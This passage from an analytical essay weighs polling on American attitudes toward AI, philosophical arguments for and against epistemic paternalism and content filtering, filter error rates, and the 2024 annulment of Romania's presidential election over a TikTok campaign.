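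Johnston traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia says it recently became aware of the accounts and hasn't been able to identify their source. The investigation doesn't establish who paid. Congressman Brian Mast had already accused Huang of using "paid minions", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. A week after Johnston's article, *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) reported allegations that 80 influencers had taken money for similar posts.

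Linvill's test applies here too. Thousands of posts show effort, and they don't show that anyone changed their mind. If money could easily buy opinions about AI, Americans should by now be enthusiastic, since the industry's side has far more of it. Only 9% are. (The sums aren't strictly comparable, because political money also pays for candidates' campaigns.)

The timing also counts against both accusations. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post from Artificial Futures, gives the earlier figures for Pew's question. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Most of the rise therefore came well before the campaigns that people complained about in 2026, and the spending on both sides has hardly moved the total.

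News coverage is harder to rule out as a cause, because ChatGPT and the alarming headlines about it arrived together. But American headlines can't fully explain public opinion. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert 2026) reports widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality in a Pew survey of 37 countries.

### Are these real opinions?

Steady totals don't prove that individuals hold steady views. If many people had nonattitudes, as Converse thought they did about electric power and housing, their random answers would add up to much the same total every year. To find out whether individuals' views are steady, researchers would have to ask the same people the question twice.

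If people with no view picked one of Pew's three answers at random, a third of them would say they were more excited than concerned. Only 9% of the whole sample gave that answer, so at most 27% can have been guessing in this way. People without a view might instead have chosen the middle answer, so some of the 37% who did may have no real opinion. In the 2024 survey, a third of the public also admitted they weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them.

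Surveys that anyone can sign up for online are much worse. Roser left them out, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% did. Most of the difference probably comes from people clicking any answer to get to the end.

The wording of a poll affects reported optimism about AI more than reported worry. When Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share is close to Pew's 52%, but the positive share is nearly four times Pew's. The two questions aren't identical, but it looks as though many people who lean positive about AI choose a neutral answer when offered one, and most worried people don't.

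Quinnipiac's most quoted number should be read with more caution. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But the question brought up the danger, and 35 of the 73 points come from people who were only "somewhat concerned", an easy answer to give an interviewer. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, points out that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

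The same poll found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People give up nothing by agreeing in a survey, so these figures show which way they lean but not how much they would sacrifice for these policies.

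CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about science and worried about jobs. Zaller and Feldman describe people torn between two considerations, who might well answer like this. *Understanding support for AI regulation* found that many respondents held both hopeful and fearful views.

### Following a party

Cue-taking on AI seems to have started late. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats from 2021, but by 2025 the two were equally worried, according to Pew Research Center (2025). The share of Republicans who were worried fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Roser puts the 2026 shares at 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans.

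The changes since 2023 are what one would expect if people were following their leaders, since Trump returned to office in 2025 as a champion of the AI industry. The earlier rise in worry is harder to explain this way, because Democrats became 15 points more worried while their own party held the presidency.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken days after Trump's "hoax" remarks, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. That 24-point gap is much wider than the 7-point gap Pew found in June, but the difference may not be due to Trump. The two polls asked different questions, and YouGov uses a panel that people sign up for, the kind of survey Roser excluded. Pew's next round will be a fairer test because it can repeat its old question.

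*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence? (2025)* found that supporters of the Green Party in Germany and the Democrats in the United States were more likely than others to want limits on what AI systems produce, for safety or to reduce bias. The study attributes this partly to signals from party leaders. Another possible explanation is that people who worry about safety or bias choose those parties.

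Leaders seem to have followed voters on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze their construction and said he did so after listening to constituents. Politicians often say this, but it is hard to see which leader his voters could have been copying, since the president supported data centres.

The Artificial Futures blogger expects this to change. He predicts that some politician will build a movement on the slogan "ban it", because worried voters already exist and "need a vehicle". People's views on AI may then start to follow party lines, as their views on immigration and taxes do, which would make it harder for pollsters to distinguish worry about AI from party loyalty.

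### Experience or headlines?

If people's views came only from the media, using AI shouldn't make much difference to those views. The evidence on this is patchy. *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* (da Costa) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which college graduates used AI the most and were the most afraid that it would take their jobs. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Young people and graduates know what chatbots can do, and many of them do the sort of work chatbots can do, so their worry is probably at least partly their own, although graduates also read more news, which may explain some of their worry.

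Other people worry about AI without having used it. The Artificial Futures post cites a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults in which 83% of one type of respondent, the "Disengaged Traditionalists", were concerned about AI and only 31% had ever used it. Even if every user in that group was concerned, 52% of the group were worried about something they had never tried. Their worry must have come from somewhere else, perhaps television or a grandson who can't find work. It may still be reasonable, just as someone can reasonably object to living next to a power station without having operated one.

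Few surveys measure both people's contact with AI and their exposure to media coverage of it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds (2025)* used a 2023 survey that asked 1,099 American adults how often they came across AI systems and how often they came across news or stories about them. But it treated the answers as background factors in a study of trust and regulation, so it wasn't designed to show which affects opinions more.

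### Who decides which risks are worth taking?

Deliberative polls offer another way to find out what people would think if they knew more. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, most participants were willing to let chatbots seem human and remember past conversations, as long as users knew about it. That is a sensible answer from people who mostly weren't specialists, though Meta makes chatbots and stood to benefit from it.

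The elitist is right that the public isn't a good judge of how likely the dangers are. In 2024 experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers, and someone who hasn't followed self-driving vehicles has little basis for an opinion either way. The same goes for whether a future AI system could escape human control. Dewey's argument that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches doesn't help here, because people haven't experienced these dangers yet.

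Suppose everyone accepted the same forecast, in which AI makes the country much richer and one worker in ten loses her job. Technical knowledge can't settle whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on how much people value security, who gets the money, and what happens to the workers who lose their jobs. Experts have no special authority on these questions, and 76% of them expect to benefit personally, so they aren't neutral either. "Slow it down but don't stop it" is a coherent answer.

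The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice. A voter might accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for better medicine but refuse a one-in-twenty chance, so she needs to know the odds, and experts disagree about them for the largest risks. Although she can't settle that disagreement, she can say how cautious she wants the government to be until the experts do. Her vote also affects people who would have chosen differently, including patients waiting for a drug that AI might help find, so even a well-informed majority would owe them a reason for its choice.

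## May anyone keep things from the public for its own good?

The elitist argument concludes that people who are hard to fool should decide what the rest may see. Its earlier steps don't support that conclusion, but there may be better reasons for it, and courts already act on something like it.

In an American criminal trial, the judge usually won't let the prosecutor bring up a defendant's earlier burglaries just to suggest that he is the kind of man who commits them. The earlier burglaries are real evidence, since a convicted burglar is more likely than most people to burgle again, but judges exclude them because jurors might give them too much weight. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman used rules like this one to introduce the idea of epistemic paternalism. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes him as saying that the rules protect jurors from their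 own "folly", just as parents keep dangerous toys away from children.

The comparison with children is a little misleading because, as Goldman noted, the rules mainly benefit defendants, who may go to prison if jurors wrongly convict them. People may accept the rules because they seem fair to defendants, whatever they think of jurors. Still, according to Dufraimont (2008), the orthodox view is that the rules exist because jurors are untrained and lack the competence to weigh evidence.

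Courts also have safeguards that are hard to copy elsewhere. The rules exist before the case begins, the lawyers on both sides know what the jury won't hear, and a higher court can overrule the judge. Jurors generally know that the law "blindfolds" them, as *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) puts it, whereas someone reading a filtered feed may not know that anything is missing. Voters, unlike jurors, decide who governs, so an official who controls what they hear before an election may be protecting the politicians who appointed her.

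### Ahlstrom-Vij's defence

The fullest defence of the practice is by Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone makes systematic mistakes in reasoning.
2. Everyone also overrates their own reasoning, so each of us sees why other people need help with it but not why we do.
3. So people won't accept the help voluntarily, even when it works.
4. Interfering with how someone inquires, without asking them, isn't always wrong.
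5. So we may interfere when the evidence shows that it will do enough good and nothing important counts against it.

The first two premises have a lot of support, including the research on the third-person effect. The third is only partly true, since millions of people happily use spam filters. The dispute is mostly about the last two. In the chapter *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij grants that he has to say when the practice is right, not just show that it isn't always wrong.

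Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, sets out his two conditions. The people who interfere must be able to show that everyone affected is highly likely to be better off than under the alternatives. Their other reasons, such as moral or political ones, must favour the interference or be neutral. One of Croce's examples is a health department that makes doctors use statistical models for their diagnoses, because doctors overestimate their own judgement. Patients would presumably gain too, so the conditions could easily hold. This rule restrains experts, though, which elitists should take into account.

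The conditions are much harder to meet for the forged clip of a candidate promising a donor that she will cut pensions. A voter who would have laughed at the clip gains nothing from its removal, and she loses a fact she might want to consider before she votes, that someone on the other side may have forged a recording. Pritchard thinks paternalists should care about more than whether people end up with true beliefs, and this case suggests why. If the clip is quietly removed, voters may be right about the candidate but know nothing about the forgery. Ahlstrom-Vij admits that a weak opposing reason needn't always rule out interference, but there are strong political reasons against letting an official choose what voters hear about the candidates competing to be that official's employers.

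Goldman thought only experts should control what others hear. Croce disagrees, arguing that an expert's job is to find true answers in a field, and that interfering well takes different intellectual virtues. A teacher who holds back a method so that her student will work out a geometry problem has to understand the student as well as geometry. Similarly, an expert on voice forgery may know very little about how pensioners in a particular town will interpret a clip.

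In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, the philosopher Emma Bullock presents a dilemma for anyone who would impose true beliefs on people. If true beliefs are valuable because they make people's lives go better, then imposing them is ordinary paternalism, and the paternalist has to show that they will. If they are valuable in themselves, it is hard to see why that should override the wishes of someone who doesn't want them. A doctor who tells a patient something he had asked not to know has improved his beliefs, but whether she has done him any good depends on the patient.

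### Mill on being wrong

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument against suppressing opinions. People who silence an opinion may be wrong about it, and silencing it removes the best means of finding out. Even a false opinion may contain part of the truth, and hearing it helps people understand their own.

According to the Victorian Web, Mill considers the objection that we shouldn't refuse to act just because we may be mistaken. Governments levy taxes and judges send people to prison on beliefs that could be false, so on this view governments may also suppress an opinion that they have good grounds to think false and dangerous. Mill replies that we are entitled to rely on a belief because anyone has been free to refute it and nobody has, so a government that bans attempts to refute a belief gives up its grounds for confidence in it.

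This reply works very well against banning an opinion such as "the vaccine is dangerous", but less well against removing a single forged recording. A platform can take the recording down while leaving everyone free to argue that it is genuine, that the candidate would cut pensions, or that the authority is corrupt. Mill also allowed for cases where there is no time to argue. He thought a newspaper should be free to write that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may stop a man from shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The forged recording is a different case because voters at home are not a mob, but two days is still a short time to answer a lie.

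Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out another weakness in Mill's argument. He defends free speech by appealing to the value of true beliefs, but in a particular case something else, such as security, might matter more. An elitist could therefore accept everything Mill says and still favour removing the clip.

*Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear* draws attention to the darker side of Mill's view of human nature and argues that, if he was right, there is good reason to tolerate a great deal of false or hateful speech. Censors are people too, so the worse people are, the more dangerous it is to give some of them the power to censor. A low opinion of the public, which is usually used to argue for censorship, can therefore also be a reason to oppose it.

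### Scanlon, Strauss and lies

In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a principle that doesn't depend on how often censors make mistakes. The state may not justify restricting speech by saying that the speech will give people false beliefs, or that it will lead them to do harm by convincing them that the harm is worth doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes this as a limit on the state's justifications rather than a right to speak. The state may still ban loudspeakers at night because of the noise. Scanlon thought it could also stop an inventor from publishing an easy recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe gives people the means to kill rather than a reason to.

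Scanlon thought that people who see themselves as equals, able to decide for themselves what to believe, couldn't accept a state with the power to decide for them. Under his principle, an official can't justify removing the clip by saying that she is protecting the country from misled voters rather than the voters from themselves, because the clip would still harm the country only through what it led people to believe.

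By the end of the 1970s, Scanlon himself thought it was too strict, because it would wrongly rule out laws against deceptive advertising. He came to weigh people's interest in making up their own minds against other interests, including their interest in not living among falsehoods. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) still finds the original argument useful, though he notes that the paper is "mostly now disowned" by Scanlon.

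In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991), the law professor David Strauss defends a "persuasion principle", under which the government may not suppress speech because it is likely to persuade people of something harmful. Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* applies this to controversial speakers at Harvard, where it implies that students who object should stay away. Strauss makes an exception for lies because a liar controls what the listener has to reason with and uses her mind for the liar's own purposes. He sees this as much the same wrong that a censor commits, so the reason the government must not censor also allows it to stop liars. *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) observes that theories of free speech based on autonomy tend to support restricting deception, at least when the restriction protects the people whom the liar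 would deceive.

This is probably the best argument for acting against the clip, and it doesn't require a low opinion of voters, since clever people can also believe a good forgery. It applies to the forger, who knows the candidate never said those words, but not to a pensioner who forwards the clip because she is worried and thinks it is real.

The exception also doesn't cover true statements that mislead. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that misleading but true stories did far more than flagged falsehoods to discourage Facebook users from getting vaccinated. So a government that stopped every lie would have prevented only a small part of that harm. Preventing the rest would have meant suppressing accurate journalism, which Strauss's principle forbids and most people would find much more alarming.

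### Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

Even if the people who want to filter information know better than everyone else, David Estlund thinks it doesn't follow that they may decide. In Cato Unbound, he compares the idea to reasoning, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy.

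Doctors are the usual example of experts we let decide for others. Estlund (2007) points out in *Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, without which even the best surgeon may not operate. Most people never consented to their government's authority, so the government needs some other basis for it. Estlund proposes that the justification must be acceptable to every point of view that isn't crazy, vicious or otherwise disqualified. Even if the pope knows exactly what God wants, governments may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that the pope knows. In the same way, a reasonable citizen can doubt that graduates or economists judge politics best.

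Bryan Caplan, whom Estlund was criticising, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities are bossy too. He argued that economists who stop a majority from imposing a tariff are stopping it from bossing consumers around, and that bossing people around is even more arrogant when you don't know better. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepted that majorities boss people and that some bosses are legitimate, but denied that knowing best is enough to make a boss legitimate. Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's defence of democracy came close to being circular.

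Caplan has a point about circularity, because someone has to decide which views are disqualified, and Estlund leaves the list open. But Estlund doesn't defend majority rule on fairness alone. If only fairness mattered, he says, we could toss a coin instead of holding elections, since nobody would have more influence on the result than anyone else. He thinks people want elections because they expect voters to do better than a coin. Caplan's argument about tariffs also supports limiting what any government may do to people more than it supports putting economists in charge. An official who removes a clip is interfering too, with people who only want to listen to something.

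The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the opposing case in *Against Democracy* (2016). He starts from juries as well. If jurors slept through the evidence or convicted a man because they disliked his face, it would be unjust to punish him on their verdict. Elections also impose decisions on people who can't opt out, including children and foreigners who may be bombed as a result. So Brennan thinks people have a right to competent decisions, and that it is no more insulting to deny someone a vote for lack of knowledge than to deny him a plumber's licence. He considers several ways to give knowledgeable people more power, such as extra votes for people who pass a test, or a council of well-informed citizens that could veto laws.

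Brennan is right that a vote is a small amount of power over others and needs some justification. But courts pick jurors at random and let both sides object to those who seem biased. They don't deal with incompetent jurors by choosing the best-educated citizens. Brennan's test would also face Ingham and Wiens's objection that the best-informed people may not be the best judges. Any party that wrote the questions would be tempted to choose ones its own supporters could answer.

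Even if Brennan is right, his argument doesn't support controlling what people see. He wants to keep free political speech for everybody, and if badly informed people have less power, there is less reason to worry about what they hear. Mill wanted to give the educated extra votes, but he opposed censorship.

Many people object to paternalism for the simpler reason that it is insulting. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* notes that paternalists disregard people's agency by not asking for their approval first. A voter may resent this even if she would never have listened to the clip. Ahlstrom-Vij reasonably answers that he isn't singling anyone out, because he includes himself among the people who reason badly. That removes much of the insult from a rule that binds everybody, like a rule of evidence, but less of it when an official has to listen to a recording to decide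 that other adults can't.

### What a filter removes

In the cases discussed so far, the filterers have mostly been right. In practice they make mistakes, and even a fairly accurate filter makes a surprising number when harmful material is rare.

Suppose that a platform carries 10,000 posts about an election, of which 2%, or 200, are false and harmful. Its filter catches 90% of these and wrongly removes 5% of the rest. It therefore removes 180 harmful posts and 490 of the 9,800 others. Of the 670 posts it removes, only 180, or about 27%, are harmful. In general, if b is the share of posts that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of other posts that it wrongly removes:

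harmful share of what the filter removes = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The table keeps c at 90% and varies the other two.

| Harmful posts, as a share of all posts | Other posts that the filter wrongly removes | Harmful share of what it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 20% | 5% | 82% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 90% |

So the same filter could work well on a forum full of swindlers and terribly on a site where nearly everyone is honest. A company that advertises that its filter catches 90% of misinformation has left out the most important number, which is how much other content it catches.

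An elitist can fairly reply that the filter still removed nine-tenths of the harmful posts. With these numbers, the filter does more good than harm if letting one harmful post through is more than 2.7 times as bad as removing one innocent post (490 ÷ 180). That seems clearly true for a post telling parents to give their children bleach. It is much less clearly true for a false rumour about a candidate's health, especially since users in the experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues didn't measurably change their beliefs when they saw less misinformation.

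A second check by human reviewers helps a lot. If they restored 90% of the innocent posts among the 670 and wrongly restored 5% of the harmful ones, 171 harmful posts and 49 others would stay down, so about 78% of the removals would be right. But this calculation treats the reviewers' errors as independent of the filter's, and reviewers share many of the filter designers' assumptions. Designers and reviewers who all trusted the Home Office about the British gangs, for example, would have removed the same posts. Such errors repeatedly affect the same people and opinions. They are also hard to discover, for the reason Mill gave, because the filter has hidden the evidence.

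The odds are different when an authority investigates a single recording. Suppose that, of 100 damaging recordings that candidates call fake, half really are. If investigators recognise 90% of the fakes and mistake 5% of the genuine recordings for fakes, they remove 45 fakes and 2 or 3 genuine ones. About 95% of their removals are right, but each wrong removal would hide a true scandal from voters just before an election.

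### Who chooses the filterers?

If voters choose the official who removes clips, or elect the government that appoints her, then people who supposedly can't judge a recording must be able to judge who is fit to judge recordings. If she and people like her choose themselves, they have to show that they don't share the weaknesses they see in everyone else. The evidence gives little support for this, since skill with numbers doesn't remove political bias, and politicians badly misjudge what their own voters think.

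Elitists can answer that choosing a good judge is easier than being one, just as a patient can find a competent doctor without studying medicine. Voters can also choose calmly, long before anyone plays them a forged recording. This is a good answer, but elitists who give it concede that ordinary people are fairly good at deciding whom to trust, which is most of what Mercier claims about them.

It also leaves the problem that people would choose different filterers. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many outlooks, citizens normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no single expert has authority over all of them. For example, a Catholic may reasonably trust a source that a trade unionist reasonably distrusts, and vice versa.

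Even people who filter information honestly hold a great deal of power. *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes control over the flow of evidence as a substantial power to influence what others believe. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, say that one person dominates another if he could interfere with her whenever he liked, even if he never does, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. By that standard, a reader whose news depends on the goodwill of an official or a platform owner has grounds for complaint even if no one has hidden anything from her. Fixed terms, published decisions and quick appeals to a court would reduce that power and improve most election authorities.

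### Every feed has an editor

Defenders of filtering sometimes reply that somebody has to choose what people see. A platform that receives millions of posts a day has to put something at the top, and even a feed in date order favours whoever posts most often. Chatbots can't mention everything either. On this view, some filter is unavoidable, so it might as well be a good one.

Nobody can offer the public everything, but some ways of choosing what to offer leave people much freer than others. A newspaper editor who drops a story can't stop a rival paper from printing it, and readers can buy that paper. A platform that ranks a post low but lets anyone find it by searching hardly interferes with anybody's inquiries. The platform does interfere if no search will find the post. Putting the post on the fortieth page of results is somewhere in between, and there is no sharp line between interfering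 and not interfering.

A filter that people know about and can adjust or turn off avoids most of the objections to paternalism. Somebody who sets her own feed to hide doubtful news has consented, so nobody is overriding her judgement. Ahlstrom-Vij would answer, reasonably, that the people who most need such a filter are the least likely to turn it on. A platform could partly solve this by turning the filter on by default and making it easy to turn off. This is still a nudge from people who think they know better, but anyone who minds can undo it in seconds.

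### Four ways to deal with a forgery

An authority or platform can respond to the forged clip in several ways, some of which rely much less on voters' judgment than others.

| Response | What it assumes about voters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the clip | They would be misled even with a warning and a denial beside it | Nobody can check whether the removal was a mistake |
| Label it as fake or disputed | They lack a fact and will use it if they have it | People may take clips without a label to be genuine |
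| Add a rebuttal | They can judge if they hear both sides | It takes time, and may not reach everyone who heard the clip |
| Punish the forger, or whoever paid | Nothing in particular | The forger may be abroad or anonymous, and the trial will come too late |

Just as a law against forging banknotes doesn't imply that shopkeepers are stupid, a law against forging a candidate's voice doesn't imply that voters are. It treats the forger as someone who has wronged the candidate and tried to cheat the public, whether or not anyone fell for it. The same approach suits AI companies. Requiring them to disclose any instructions telling a chatbot to push a political view would restrain the companies and leave users free to argue with the chatbot.

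Labels and rebuttals require more of people, but there is evidence that people can manage it, since Orchinik and Rand's warnings and Costello and colleagues' corrections both helped. However, Costello and colleagues' participants sat through the whole correction, whereas a voter who hears the clip in a family chat on Friday night may never come across the candidate's denial.

So withholding makes most sense when a rebuttal can't arrive in time, and the forged clip comes close to that. If the authority has strong evidence of forgery, it can ask platforms to take the clip down because somebody has stolen the candidate's voice to lie to voters. That reason would hold no matter how shrewd the voters were. The authority should announce the removal and publish its evidence, and newspapers should remain free to play the clip in their reports on the forgery, so that voters who distrust the authority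 can hear what it removed.

If the evidence is weaker, it is better to label the recording as disputed and show the candidate's denial next to it. Platforms could also stop recommending the clip to people who haven't looked for it. The worried official wanted it gone within the hour, when she would have had little to go on except the candidate's word, and a candidate who really had promised to cut pensions would deny it too. The official could correct a mistaken label the next morning, but if she removed a genuine recording and found out a week later, people would already have voted without hearing it.

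## What happened when officials and companies treated the public as easily misled?

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election two days before the runoff, a much bigger step than taking down a forged clip. Intelligence officials had reported that a TikTok campaign had lifted an obscure candidate into first place.

### Romania cancels an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. Two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the authorities declassified several intelligence notes, and on 6 December the court, on its own initiative, annulled the election and ordered it to be rerun from the start.

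The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports that Georgescu polled below 1% at the start of November and at 10.6% three days before the vote. It describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote. Organisers on Telegram told supporters which hashtags to use and how to alter videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. Some influencers didn't mark their posts as paid. One Romanian user paid $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu, who had declared that he spent nothing.

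The officials wrote that this campaign "managed to ensure his victory", but they didn't measure its effect. The polls show that voters moved towards Georgescu, but not why. Some voters may have hidden their views from pollsters, as De Nadal and Jančárik think Fico's supporters did in Slovakia.

The details are also less dramatic than the figure of 25,000. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that used one campaign hashtag in all their videos. Only 76 of these existed solely to promote Georgescu, and most belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. Another 83 accounts followed a set pattern of emoji and left 2,912 comments, almost a quarter of them from Georgescu's own account. The officials even treated the 25,000 accounts' separate internet addresses as a sign of a deliberate method, though 25,000 ordinary supporters would have separate addresses too.

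Romania had already tried a milder measure on 20 November, when the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's campaign material that lacked the legally required code. TikTok received the request the next morning and confirmed almost 30 hours later that it had blocked the posts in Romania. According to the intelligence service, Romanians could still see such material on election day.

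Some of the court's reasons concerned the campaign's conduct. Promoters hadn't labelled their election advertising, and Georgescu's declared budget of zero contradicted the intelligence notes. The court also found that the campaign had misinformed voters and so distorted the free expression of their vote, according to the summary in *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025). A country could enforce the labelling and spending rules even if every voter were hard to mislead, but the finding that the campaign distorted the vote needs evidence that the videos changed votes.

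The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, makes a similar distinction. In its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), it declined to rule on the Romanian facts but found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election. It thought that breaking the rules on money and transparency could justify it if the breach was serious enough that it may have changed the outcome, and that requiring proof that it did would set the bar too high. But it said that a court acting on its own initiative must show its evidence and must not rely on classified intelligence alone.

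Even a tiny effect could have mattered in Romania, because fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, and only the top two candidates advance to the runoff. But a tiny effect could change the result of any very close election, so that possibility alone can't justify annulling one.

The president's office still defends the ruling. According to *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026), the office conceded in November 2026 that the court's evidence was incomplete because there had been no time to verify it, but said that later checks had confirmed it. It also argued that the court didn't have to quantify the campaign's impact, since a candidate polling at 3% two weeks before the vote had won 23%. The Venice Commission would probably accept the lack of an exact figure. It would be more critical of the incomplete evidence, because it wants annulments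 to rest on clearly established facts.

### Who paid for the videos?

Within weeks, Euronews (2024) reported that an investigation by the Romanian outlet Snoop had found that the centre-right National Liberal Party paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. About 130 influencers read out a script about the qualities of a good president, and some wrote Georgescu's name in the comments. According to bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, the campaign's hashtag had changed on the platform that hired the influencers, and Georgescu's supporters used the new one. The intelligence service had listed that hashtag as indirect promotion of him.

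The agency that ran the campaign denies promoting Georgescu and says the hashtag changed without its involvement, according to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*. Neag and Cristea (2026) report in *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* that prosecutors were still working on the agency's complaint two years later. If the agency is telling the truth, an established party tried to steer voters through influencers and ended up advertising its opponent.

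Critics of the annulment have made too much of the Liberals' money. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), by the Republican majority of the US House Judiciary Committee, treats the whole alleged Russian campaign as paid for by the Liberals. But the Liberals' videos had 2.4 million views. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) counted 1.4 billion views, in Romania and abroad, for Georgescu's top dozen hashtags, nearly 600 times as many.

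The committee's point about the 25,000 accounts is stronger. The day after the annulment, TikTok told the European Commission that it had neither found nor received any evidence of such a network. TikTok was defending itself against regulators, so it had a motive to deny that the network existed, but it could also see the accounts.

The evidence of Russian meddling is thinner than many summaries suggest. International IDEA's *Presidential Elections, 4 and 18 May 2025* says the court concluded that Russian actors had meddled, but the Venice Commission points out that the decision doesn't explicitly mention outside influence. The investigative outlet VSquare reported that nobody had yet been able to prove the meddling. Dumitrescu's *US House of Representatives* reports that Nicușor Dan, the president since 2025, has said Russian meddling in European elections is well documented. Nitu's *Nicușor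 Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026) reports that he also says it wasn't the legal reason for the annulment.

### Vance in Munich

In *Remarks by the Vice President at the Munich Security Conference*, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance (2025), attacked the annulment as based on the "flimsy suspicions of an intelligence agency" and pressure from Romania's neighbours. He said that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy a democracy, it wasn't very strong to begin with. He argued that people are smart and that leaders shouldn't be afraid of their own voters. Writing for CEPA, an American think tank, Radu Tudor replied that evidence of Kremlin interference had left the court no choice.

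Vance was right that the public evidence was weak, especially on Russia. But he left out the unlabelled advertising and undeclared money, which are illegal however sensible the voters are. His remark about strength also proves less than it seems to, because a tiny effect can decide a close election in any country, as in Florida in 2000. Tudor's claim that the court had no choice is hard to accept, because the court had upheld the same vote four days earlier and could have let the runoff go ahead while prosecutors investigated the money. Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate who would have faced Georgescu in that runoff, condemned the annulment too.

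The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and protesters threw Molotov cocktails outside the Constitutional Court. In March 2025 the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint because the right to free elections he relied on applies to elections for legislatures, not for the Romanian presidency. The court did not judge the fairness of the election or the annulment, according to its *Q&A* (2025) on the case. In August 2026 Romania's High Court allowed Georgescu to be tried for alleged actions against the constitutional order, according to *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* (Dumitrescu, 2026).

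The rerun in May 2025 went fairly well. George Simion, a right-wing nationalist, won the first round but lost the second to Dan, who took 53.6%. Turnout was 53.2% in the first round, slightly above the 52.6% in the annulled one, and 64.7% in the second, so Romanians evidently hadn't given up on voting. But cancelling one election over outside influence had given every later loser a reason to ask for the same. Two days after conceding, Simion asked the court to annul this election too, alleging influence from France and Moldova. The court refused.

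Nobody knows whether Georgescu would have won the runoff, or how many votes the TikTok campaign gained him. No data can settle whether the court stole his victory, as his supporters can say, or saved the country, as his opponents can say. Comparing similar users who had and hadn't seen the videos would have helped estimate the campaign's effect, but only TikTok had the records to do this. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) uses the Romanian election as a case study in the dispute between researchers and platforms over access to data.

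### Facebook and the origin of Covid

In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook expanded its list of false claims to remove to include the claim that COVID-19 was man-made. The pandemic was killing thousands of people every day, and Facebook feared that false claims about the virus and the vaccines would discourage people from protecting themselves.

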